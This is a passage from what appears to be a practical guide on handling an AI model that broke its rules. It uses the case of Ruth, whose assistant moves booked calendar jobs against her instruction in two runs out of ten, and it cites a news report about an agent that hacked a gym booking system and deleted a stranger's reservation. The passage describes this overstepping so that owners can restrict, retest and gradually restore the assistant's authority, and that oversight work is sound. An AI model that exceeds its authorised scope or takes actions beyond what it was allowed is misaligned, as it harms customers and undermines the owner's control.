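3. Tell the people affected. Mr Hale has a promise of Thursday that Ruth is about to break, so she phones him herself. She looks in the sent folder to see whether the assistant wrote to Mrs Okafor. If it didn't, and the frame will be ready on time, there is no need to trouble her. Andrew did have his agent write to the software company about the flaw. But IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* notes that nothing suggests anyone told the gym member who lost the place.

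4. Identify the fault. Ruth reads the notes, the instructions and the log, and runs the calendar test. Suppose she finds that her rule about booked jobs was in the instructions, there was no misleading note, and the assistant still moves a booked job in two runs out of ten. It has exceeded its authorised scope.

5. Narrow the authority to fit the fault. If a bad note had been the cause, she would only need to restrict the work that the note affected. If she had been wrong about what the assistant could change, she would check its other connections for similar surprises. Breaking a clear rule is more worrying, because the assistant may break other rules too. She makes the calendar read-only, and for now she also approves every message that promises a date and every payment. It can go on answering questions about opening hours, where she has a long record of good replies and there is little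 for it to overstep.

6. Retest on new cases that put the rule under pressure, such as a customer who begs for an earlier date or offers to pay double. After two failures in ten, a few good results prove little. By the rule of three, she would need about 30 clean runs to be 95% confident that it breaks the rule less than 10% of the time. If she changes the instructions along the way, she starts the count again.

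7. Extend authority again one stage at a time. First the assistant suggests changes to the calendar, then it makes them after she approves. She may decide to leave it there. Two customers want the same day perhaps once a month, so it would take two and a half years of real clashes to collect 30 more cases, and approving each one takes her less than a minute.
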